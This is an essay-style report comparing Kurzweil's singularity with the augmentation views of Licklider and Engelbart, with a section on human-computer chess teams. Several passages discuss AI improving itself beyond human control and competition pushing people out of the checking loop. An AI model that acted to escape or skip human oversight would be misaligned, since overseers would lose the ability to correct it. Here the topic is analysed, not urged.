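# Futures for people and computers without a singularity

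## Kurzweil's singularity and what counts as an alternative

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in human affairs, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, so fast and deep that earlier ways of predicting them would fail. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045 and adds his own prediction that people will merge with the machines. Other writers expect people and computers to keep changing together without a break of this kind. Some of them think that machine intelligence will level off, others that institutions will adopt it slowly, and others that people can choose to keep it as a tool or slow it down.

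Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most writers mean AI that matches people across the ordinary range of intellectual tasks. Strong AGI is a stricter notion, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do on a computer, including learning and adapting, at least as well as top humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might read the code, change it, run the tests and try again until they pass. Agency is separate from ability, so an agent can be quite stupid and a very able system might only answer questions.

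In 2026 several heads of technology companies began to say that the singularity was already under way. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements by Elon Musk in January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in October. The founders of the payments firm Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. Their evidence was that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies incorporated through Stripe had more than doubled. These figures are good evidence that people are starting businesses faster, but they don't show that a singularity in any of the older senses has begun, because they don't measure whether any machine exceeds human intelligence or whether anyone is about to merge with one.

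### Three ideas under one word

In astrophysics, a singularity is a theoretical point where gravity is so strong that the equations for spacetime stop making sense. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* compares it to dividing by zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technological change kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching a point after which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, cites this remark but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than progress driven by a superhuman intellect.

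The idea of a superhuman intellect came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

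Most of Good's argument follows from his definition. If a machine beats everyone at everything intellectual, then it beats everyone at machine design. The definition doesn't specify how large each gain would be or how long it would take. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or improvements might become so much harder to find that even a cleverer designer needs longer for the next one. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. That process can run at any speed, and it may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

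Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, adopted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and argued that it would limit what people could foresee. He describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". He argues by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would open a similar gap between itself and people. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. He asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. The distinction matters to his claim about prediction. If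 only speed changed, a forecaster could take what people would have done anyway and predict that it would happen sooner, but that method fails for a mind different in kind.

Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four include people, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

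Kurzweil took up Vinge's word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Unlike Vinge, he starts from the long record of falling computing costs, and he concludes that people and machines will merge. Writers often conflate these ideas. The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, treats the singularity as Kurzweil's later name for Good's intelligence explosion, but in Good's account machines leave people behind rather than merging with them. Kurzweil also differs from Vinge over prediction. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and places the merger in the fifth. He then describes the sixth, in which far more refined forms of intelligence spread, although a strict reading of Vinge's definition would rule out forecasts beyond the fifth.

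### Kurzweil's argument, step by step

Kurzweil's first premise is a measurement of how fast computing has grown. On the radio programme Science Friday, he described this growth as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means growth by a constant percentage each year. The line passes through several kinds of hardware, from relays to discrete transistors to integrated circuits. In a talk transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that computation per constant dollar had increased 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every eighteen months. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an unofficial outline of Kurzweil's 2024 book, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for digital computing. Kurzweil adds that better software multiplies the gain from hardware.

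Kurzweil explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. When one kind of device nears its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced relays. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, counts this among the questionable assumptions in his case, since it requires a new technology to be ready each time an old one reaches its limits. The record supports Kurzweil so far, because the exponential trend has continued through several such replacements. But past replacements are weaker support than a reason why there must always be another.

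In 1999 Kurzweil used this trend in computation to predict that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He says Stanford University held a conference on the prediction, where about 80% of the several hundred experts agreed that it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years. He has not moved the date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him defending it on the Moonshots podcast against Musk's forecast of 2026. He expected that systems would resemble AGI by 2026 but would not yet convince people. His standard is a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In his version, according to *Three AI Futures*, the machine must excel in every domain of human cognition.

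Many critics attack the argument at this point. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the inference from faster hardware to human-level intelligence, and Kurzweil answered him. *Three AI Futures* raises two further doubts. One is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fabricate too much to develop into AGI. The other is that part of intelligence may not be computable, because nobody knows how to represent practical skill or common sense in a form a machine can process. The doubt about fabrication has weakened. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 unsolved problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through them, so nobody yet knows how much of the work is correct. Even so, it is now hard to argue that AI is far from expert level in every field. Mathematics is a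 favourable case, though, because a proof is either correct or not, and success there is little evidence of common sense.

Kurzweil expects something close to Good's loop to follow human-level AI. In the 2024 book, he writes that taking people out of AI development will speed it up enormously because computers work much faster than people. He expects people to begin merging with AI soon afterward. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he told an audience in October 2025 that in the 2030s robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to the cloud (remote computers reached over a network). He compared the result to having a phone in one's brain. The connection would run to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, and would add artificial neurons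 that do not have to fit inside the skull. He expects human intelligence to have grown a millionfold by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI", and this is what he means by the singularity. He also expects that, from roughly 2032, medical progress will give people who look after their health most diligently at least a year of life for every year they live through.

*Three AI Futures* presents the merger as a change in Kurzweil's thinking, with machines replacing humanity in his 2005 account and a more appealing version following in 2024. This does not fit the other accounts of his books. Kahn finds the merger already in the 2005 book, and The New Republic traces it to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which Kurzweil wrote that body and brain would evolve together with technology. He seems to have held this view since at least 1999.

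The brain link is the step with the least evidence. Cheaper computation may make such a link more useful, but it does not establish when surgeons, regulators and patients will have a safe one. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a firm that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, found the firm still at the pre-clinical stage, with some experiments on mice and a non-working mock-up of the cap. Musk's firm Neuralink has gone further and implanted chips in roughly a dozen people, letting patients with paralysis control a computer by thought. This is a remarkable aid, but far from an extension of the neocortex. Kurzweil defends his timing by predicting that simulated "digital trials" will replace trials on human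 patients, so his date for the link depends on a second forecast, about medicine.

The millionfold gain also depends on more than the hardware trend. At one doubling every sixteen months, a dollar in 2045 would buy about 33,000 times as much computation as in 2025, after fifteen doublings. Kurzweil's millionfold figure measures something different, since it compares the merged mind with the unaided brain, not with the chips of 2025. To derive it from the hardware trend, he has to make assumptions about how much computation each person can afford, how well software uses it, and how much of it a brain can use through the link.

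### People with computers, in Kurzweil's account

Kurzweil, like his opponents, wants computers to help people think. Augmentation means using computers to increase what people can understand and do while people still set the aims, and Kurzweil describes his whole programme in nearly those terms. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he calls putting language into machines "a way of us expanding who we are" and says that people are by definition creatures who expand how they think. At the Subsense event, he complained that a smartphone slows down access to AI because it is outside the body. On this view, the phone and the brain link are two stages of one development, and the link removes the delay.

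Whether people would still set the aims after merging with machines is a separate question. If a mind grows a millionfold by adding machinery, its biological part supplies about one millionth of its capacity. Kurzweil regards the whole as the person and argues that merged people would be better able to act on their own values. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, thinks that after too many changes the person who remains may not be the same one, and that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Measuring chips or brains seems unlikely to settle this, since the two could agree on every physical fact about the merged mind and still disagree about whose mind it was. Their disagreement shows why "people working with computers" is too loose a description to pick out a rival to Kurzweil's future, which itself fits the description until quite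 late.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

People use "runaway" loosely for at least three kinds of growth, which have very different outcomes. Let *x* be a growing quantity, such as the ability of the best AI system on some scale, and let *x'* be its growth per year. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and the constant *k* is 0.1 a year.

Under exponential growth, *x' = kx*, so each year's gain is a fixed share of what is already there. If *k* = 0.1 and *x* starts at 1, the solution is *x = e^(0.1t)*, where *t* is the number of years. The quantity doubles about every 6.9 years, for ever, and reaches 7.4 after 20 years.

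Under hyperbolic growth, the gain rises more than in proportion to *x*. With *x' = kx^1.5*, the solution is *x = 1/(1 − 0.05t)²*, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 20 years, when the denominator reaches zero. The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1, and the next 2.9. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 20 years.

Logistic growth has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, the equation is *x' = kx(1 − x/10)*. The term in brackets is close to 1 at the start, so growth is almost exponential at first. As *x* nears 10, the term approaches 0 and growth slows. The solution, *x = 10/(1 + 9e^(−0.1t))*, gives 4.5 after 20 years.

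| Year | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.4 | infinite |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend in real data would have to end before the date of the singularity. After five years the three values are so close that modest measurement errors would hide the difference, so anyone judging the debate from only the start of a curve cannot tell which of the three it is.

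Kurzweil's curves are exponential, so they stay finite at every date. That would be true even if the growth rate itself grew exponentially. According to the outline by expanding.mind, he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for radical transformation, not to mean a literal infinity. The shape of his curve therefore cannot single out 2045. An exponential also has no steep part of its own, although he writes in the 2024 book of reaching the "steep part" of the exponential trend. On an ordinary graph, an exponential looks flat and then steep wherever the graph ends, and on a logarithmic graph it is a straight line. The date has to come from a threshold that he sets along the curve and from his expectations about the merger.

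Good's verbal argument describes a feedback from *x* to *x'*, which all three curves have, so it is consistent with any of them. The outcome depends on whether improvements become harder to find as machines get better.

### Four questions for a rival account

In this report, an alternative is an account of the future in which people and computers keep developing together without the kind of break that Vinge defined. Such an account can differ from Kurzweil's on four questions: how fast change happens, what drives it, whether people and machines stay distinct, and what prevents a runaway.

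Anyone who answers a question about speed has to say what is speeding up. The price of computation, the ability of the best systems and the use of those systems in places such as hospitals and law firms can all change at different rates. Economists call the last of these diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy and includes the changes in organisations, laws and habits that its use requires. Kurzweil expects exponential change in all three, with little delay between the laboratory and daily life. Someone could accept his whole graph of computing costs and still expect offices to change at their usual pace.

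Kurzweil attributes the change to tools that help build better tools, and later to AI that designs AI. Vinge adds a social cause. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. An alternative account can accept these forces and hold that others, such as users' aims or institutions' rules, steer or outweigh them.

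People can be more or less distinct from their machines. Someone who carries a phone is still a separate being, and so, fairly clearly, is someone with an implant that moves a cursor. Someone whose brain does most of its thinking in the cloud is a different case. A rough test is whether the person would still be there, with the same aims, if the machine were switched off. Kurzweil expects people to fail this test by 2045 and welcomes it. But separateness alone doesn't make an account an alternative to the singularity, because people and machines also stay separate in Good's intelligence explosion, with people far behind.

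Anyone who expects no singularity has to explain what would prevent runaway growth. Kurzweil names nothing that would, though he grants that the dangers of AI are real and thinks people can control them. The constraint might be a limit on what machines can do, the rising difficulty of each new discovery, the slowness of institutions, a decision to build systems of a certain kind, or an agreement between governments. Unlike a natural limit, a design rule or treaty lasts only as long as people keep to it, and Vinge argues that competition will lead them to abandon it.

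## Licklider and Engelbart on computers as aids to thought

The idea that computers should extend human thinking instead of overtaking it is a few years older than Good's intelligence explosion. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, proposed a close working partnership between people and computers. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a research programme for using computers to raise human intellectual ability. At the time, someone with a problem usually took it to a programmer and waited days for a printout. Both men expected enormous gains from letting people work with the machine directly, and neither thought these gains depended on machines becoming cleverer than people.

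### Licklider's working day

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the term "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wanted a similarly close partnership between people and computers, but he found no existing example. With older machines, a person supplied all the direction and the machine extended the person's arm or eye. Designers of some newer control systems had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and kept human operators for the remaining jobs. Licklider did not count this as symbiosis because the operators were there mainly to help the machine.

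Licklider based his case partly on a record of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957, which he kept because he could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, which meant finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the data and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he chose his problems largely by whether he could manage the clerical work.

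Licklider knew this was thin evidence. He was his own only subject, and he gave up the detailed version of the study when he found that he was mainly keeping records. If the 85% figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would let him finish his work 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, because the other 15% would still take as long as before. A computer that did the preparation ten times as fast as he did would make him 4.3 times as fast overall. The limit of 6.7 applies only if he does the last 15% himself and works on a fixed list of problems. With the clerical work out of the way, he could also attempt problems that he would once have avoided, but that gain can't be estimated from his record.

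In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with rare events that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. They would also do what they could in diagnosis and pattern recognition, but with "a clearly secondary status". He wanted computers to help people formulate questions as well as answer them, and to respond quickly enough for a commander in the middle of a battle.

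The division reflects the computers of 1960, which followed predetermined steps and halted when something unforeseen happened. Licklider observed that people give each other goals but give computers a course to follow, and he wanted computers that could work from goals because he thought a real partnership would need them. This is awkward for his scheme, because such a computer would be close to an agent and could take over some of the work he reserved for people. The unreleased OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematical papers of October 2026 did far more than the clerical 85%, even if some of its proofs turn out to be wrong.

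Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. A program for plane geometry already proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes, and he thought it sensible to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. If symbiosis took five years to develop, people would have fifteen years to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Machines had not taken over by 1980, so the interim has outlasted the study group's estimate, but Licklider gave no reason to expect it to last for any particular time. Its length matters because an interim of 500 years would be an alternative to Kurzweil's future rather than a short delay before it.

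### Engelbart's system and the brick

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back. He hoped better aids would bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

On this view every competent adult is already augmented. Engelbart sorts the aids into four kinds:

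- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including those for handling symbols
- language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them
- methodology, meaning the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems
- training, meaning the practice that makes the other three usable

Engelbart called the combination of a person and their aids to thought an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology, with training in their use. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim, but only in the sense that the whole system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

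To show how the parts affect each other, Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a stylus attached. The writer slides the stylus over a line of an old draft, and the machine types a copy. At first this only saves typing. But easier rearranging also lets the writer put thoughts down in any order and sort them afterwards, follow more complicated trains of thought, and keep files that would once have been too much trouble. These new habits then create uses for other tools. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, calls this the co-evolution of a "Human System" and a "Tool System".

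Engelbart wanted to test whether the means of handling symbols affects how people think. The effects of a much better tool were hard to picture, so he made a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick, and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise. Anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and writing the same passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart thought that in a civilisation with no better pencil, people would have kept records differently, so commerce and government would have developed differently too, and fewer people would have had the patience for long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments.

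The trial showed only that a pencil attached to a brick is hard to write with. The rest is a thought experiment, and Engelbart presented his general claim, that the means of writing and drawing affects both a culture's language and its capacity for intellectual work, as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, but even if a bad pencil would have held people back a great deal, a tool better than a pencil might not help them as much. Once writing is easy, the main obstacle may be something else, such as a shortage of good ideas. Licklider's record supports Engelbart here, since it suggests that at least one researcher with ordinary pencils still lost most of his time to clerical work.

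### Bootstrapping

Engelbart proposed to start with computer programmers because they could work alone on realistic problems, and anyone could check the result by running the program. He also reasoned that researchers who build tools for thinking face hard intellectual problems themselves, and that much of their work is programming. If they improved their programming tools, they could use them to build the next ones. This idea became the centre of his strategy.

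Engelbart recommended letting a group of four to six people do whatever programming their own research required. He expected any progress to be obvious, and if they saw none after a year or so, they should bring in more scientific methods. Later, one team would go on making tools for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into practical systems for outsiders. He suspected that by then the hardest problem might be getting the outside world to adopt them.

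Engelbart was able to try this in his own laboratory. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, his group built NLS, an interactive computer system that included the mouse, in the mid-1960s, and the teams immediately used their new tools in their own work. Engelbart showed the system to the public in 1968 in a live demonstration, which lasted 90 minutes according to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. He edited text on a screen and followed links between documents, at a time when most computer users never operated the machine themselves. He also presented his method, and the Doug Engelbart Institute records that he told the audience the experimental system was for the everyday use of the people developing it.

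The demonstration is good evidence that a small group can build tools of this kind by using them in its own work. It is weaker evidence that the gains compound, because an audience that saw the system on one afternoon could not tell whether each round of improvement came faster than the last. The Institute claims that the laboratory produced more breakthroughs than perhaps any other before or since. Even if this is right, talented staff or an unexplored field could explain it as well as bootstrapping could.

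Bootstrapping resembles Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, because in both the product improves the producer. But Engelbart's loop includes people, who have to learn each new tool before it helps them. He believed that the human mind learns in steps, each depending on earlier ones, and cannot take large leaps.

If each round of new tools makes a group 20% more effective, and the first round takes ten months to build, then the group builds the second in 8.3 months, the third in 6.9, and so on. Even infinitely many rounds would take only five years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind with a true mathematical singularity.

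Suppose the group also needs two months to learn each new set of tools. After ten rounds it is 6.2 times as effective as at the start and can build the next set in 1.6 months, less time than it takes to learn it. Building time keeps shrinking, but no round can take less than two months, so growth settles towards 20% every two months. Learning time has turned runaway growth into exponential growth, but effectiveness still doubles in under eight months. For change to be gradual as well as finite, the gains in each round would have to be smaller or the training longer.

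In practice people often avoid the training. Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, wrote that a bulldozer augments digging far more than a shovel does but takes much more training to use well. He complained that the computer industry had settled for tools that beginners could use immediately. One website for finding knowledge, for example, had dropped its more powerful search tools because test users found them difficult. After fifty years of what he called marvellous progress, he still thought that computers did too little for groups with very hard problems, such as organisations that respond to disasters.

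His complaint helps to explain why bootstrapping spread so slowly outside the laboratory. A user can now make a request to a chatbot in ordinary words, with almost no training. If people no longer have to learn each new tool, the step that slowed Engelbart's loop gets shorter. They still have to learn enough to judge the answer, which may take as long as ever but is easier to skip.

### Vinge's road through the user

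In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge accepts much of what Engelbart hoped for and treats it as another way to reach the singularity. He argues that whenever people improve their access to information or their ability to pass it on, they have in some sense gone beyond natural intelligence. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected this approach to be easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and adding to that mind should be simpler than working out what it is and then building a machine with the same abilities. In his view, progress speeds up once a greater-than-human intelligence exists, whether it is a machine or a person using one. He thought the Internet, as a combination of people and machines, might be the first to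 reach that level of intelligence.

The claim that this route is easier has held up poorly. Vinge assumed that AI researchers would first have to find out what people really are. Developers of large language models instead trained their systems on enormous amounts of human writing, without an agreed theory of the mind. Direct links to the brain have developed much more slowly. Vinge noted that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million. But he thought that adding a fast link to the brain's existing paths would be vastly harder, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the equipment. The implants of 2026, which let a few patients with paralysis control a computer, are still among the more modest possibilities he listed.

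Vinge's more basic claim, that augmentation could lead to a singularity at all, does not depend on augmentation being easier. Engelbart's point that native intelligence stays the same does not answer this claim, because he also says that the combined system has greater intelligence. A better answer is that amplifying intelligence is not enough to bring about a singularity. By Engelbart's reckoning, a literate person with a pencil already has greater intelligence than an unaided person. If Vinge's guess about intelligence tests was right, a person with a workstation in 1993 had greater intelligence still, yet the future did not become unforeseeable. Vinge's claim needs more than amplification. In his account, the minds beyond the singularity exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and parts of a self can be copied or merged, which is far beyond what a person at a keyboard can do.

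Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI, but he was disappointed. Amplifying a few people could create what one of his reviewers called a sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution have also made people competitive, and he thought that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. This is a good reason not to assume that a future is safe because people remain in it. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* still lists intelligence amplification among the possible paths to the singularity, as the "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interaction.

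### What augmentation needs to remain an alternative

Licklider's and Engelbart's accounts imply slower change than Kurzweil expects, even if computing costs fall as he predicts. Cheaper computation does not make people learn proportionately faster, so a person with a computer improves more slowly than the computer alone. Adoption is slower still if people have to change how they work. Neither man gave a growth rate, though, and in 1962 Engelbart did not expect the improvements to end soon.

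Engelbart also differs from Kurzweil on what drives progress. Kurzweil relies on a trend that continues from one kind of hardware to the next. Engelbart thought that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, so research on augmentation should be a deliberate public effort. By 2003 he had concluded that markets would not provide it. He said they reward better tricycles, which a beginner can ride at once, and neglect the bicycle, which takes practice. He also expected the returns on ordinary improvement to diminish eventually, and he wanted governments and groups of companies to fund research into how organisations improve. The returns on that research could diminish too, and augmentation would then slow down even if nobody chose to slow it.

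People and machines stay distinct in this future, at least in body. Engelbart gives the example of an architect who designs a house on a screen while the computer works out where the sun will glare. If someone switched off the computer, the architect would lose a lot of time but still know what house he wanted. Licklider's comparison with the fig tree implies a deeper dependence, and he expected that in many tasks nobody would be able to say which partner had contributed what. Vinge hints at a more precise test, suggesting that the bandwidth of a connection might mark where one self ends and another begins. By that test, augmentation stays separate from Kurzweil's merger as long as the channel between person and machine is narrow.

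The loop can't run away because people have to understand each improvement, and not just approve it, before the next one builds on it. The 1962 report includes a fictional demonstration in which a user starts a routine for defining a new concept and the computer then runs it, asking him questions until it has a definition. The user says that people find these definitions hard to improve. He still sets the aim, because he chose to start the routine, but he could easily stop checking the result. If he did, he would become one of Licklider's leftover operators, and the loop would run at the machine's speed.

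Competition favors leaving people out, because every check by a person takes time and a rival who skips it will finish sooner. Keeping the person is worthwhile only if they catch errors or make choices that the machine would get wrong, and experiments are needed to find out whether people still do. If they don't, people will stay in the loop only where law or custom keeps them there, and Vinge expected both to fail. Licklider's interim therefore lasts as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone, or as long as people are willing to accept the delay.

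## Human and machine teams, from freestyle chess to language models

Chess is a good test of how long a person with a machine keeps doing better than the machine alone, because players keep exact records of results and machines overtook people at the game long ago. Since 1998, players have held contests in which a person may consult a chess program, or engine.

### Advanced chess and the amateurs of 2005

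Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls thinking that people and computers might do better as partners, because each was strong where the other was weak. He called the new game advanced chess. In its first match, at León in Spain in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer running a chess engine of his choice.

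A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought this was because he had been the better calculator and the machines now calculated for both of them. Six games is a small sample, and the players had little time to consult their machines. But his explanation is reasonable, because a tool that does the same job for everyone removes the advantage of whoever used to do it best.

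In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Players call a mixed team a centaur, after the half-man, half-horse creature. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, titled players working with computers made up six of the eight quarter-finalists, and the one machine playing without human help lost badly to a grandmaster with a less powerful machine. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had already been eliminated.

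The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1381. Grandmasters are rated about 2500 or higher. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1685 playing without a computer would score about one point in 110 games against an opponent rated 2500.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them, and each man investigated different ones. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, and that any engine could miss consequences just beyond its search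 depth.

The decisive game in the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, shows how this helped. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games between engines and had found a strong sixteenth move in a correspondence game from several months before. The pair were still following their preparation at that point, so they had more time on the clock than at the start. Later, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The pair played a queen move instead, because it forced Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns, and they won.

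Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Many writers on work and technology have repeated this lesson, but the result supports it less firmly than its fame suggests. The final against Dobrov consisted of three draws and one win. The amateurs were also weak only at chess without a computer, and were probably among the most practised people in the world at playing with one.

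A larger study supports the part of the lesson about skill. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional chess, centaur chess and engine chess, where engines make the moves and people only select and tune the engines. The data came from 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. Skill at conventional chess no longer explained who won once engines took part. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. The study compares people who all have engines, so it can't show whether the best of them beat the best engine alone.

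### How the advantage shrank

An early sign of trouble for human and machine teams came in June 2007, when a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in a field of 112, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then came sixth in the final, which the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives a likely reason for the difference. Centaurs did better in all-play-all events, where they could prepare for known opponents, than in open tournaments with pairings at short notice.

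*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to judge every move in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in computer-only games of the same years. The freestyle teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often than the computers did, and had 85 of the 100 best performances by that measure. Their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. Much of this difference came from one series of computer matches with longer thinking times, so the two groups were probably close in strength.

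A 2014 tournament allowed a direct comparison between centaurs and unaided engines. Before every round, each of the 30 players could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between the two. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which is 55.7% of the points. They had White, which moves first, in 54 of those games, and scored 64.8% with White and 44.0% with Black. At those rates, they would have scored 54.4% with an equal share of colours. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a split of wins at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

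A centaur team led by Anson Williams won that tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The win alone is weak evidence for centaurs, since they made up about five-sixths of the field. Nickel's account is more informative because it describes how people helped and harmed their teams. They could compare engines that disagreed, choose between moves that an engine rated as equal, and spend longer on critical positions. But they also lost time operating the machines, misread the output and entered wrong moves. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check available but chose an exchange that led to a draw, because several engines had rated the two moves as about equal. His opponent noticed the win on his own screen, where a different engine was analysing the check.

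Three years later the difference had almost gone. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, one of the participants, compiled an unofficial performance table for a 2017 tournament. After twenty rounds, an engine called Zor led those who had played more than one game with 2600 rating points, and the best centaur had 2589. An 11-point gap gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 51.6%, and Ozymandias had corrected some results by hand, so the order at the top means little. He still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the question was moot. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion that Ozymandias took part in, another participant warned that with so many draws, mouse slips and lost connections would decide the results.

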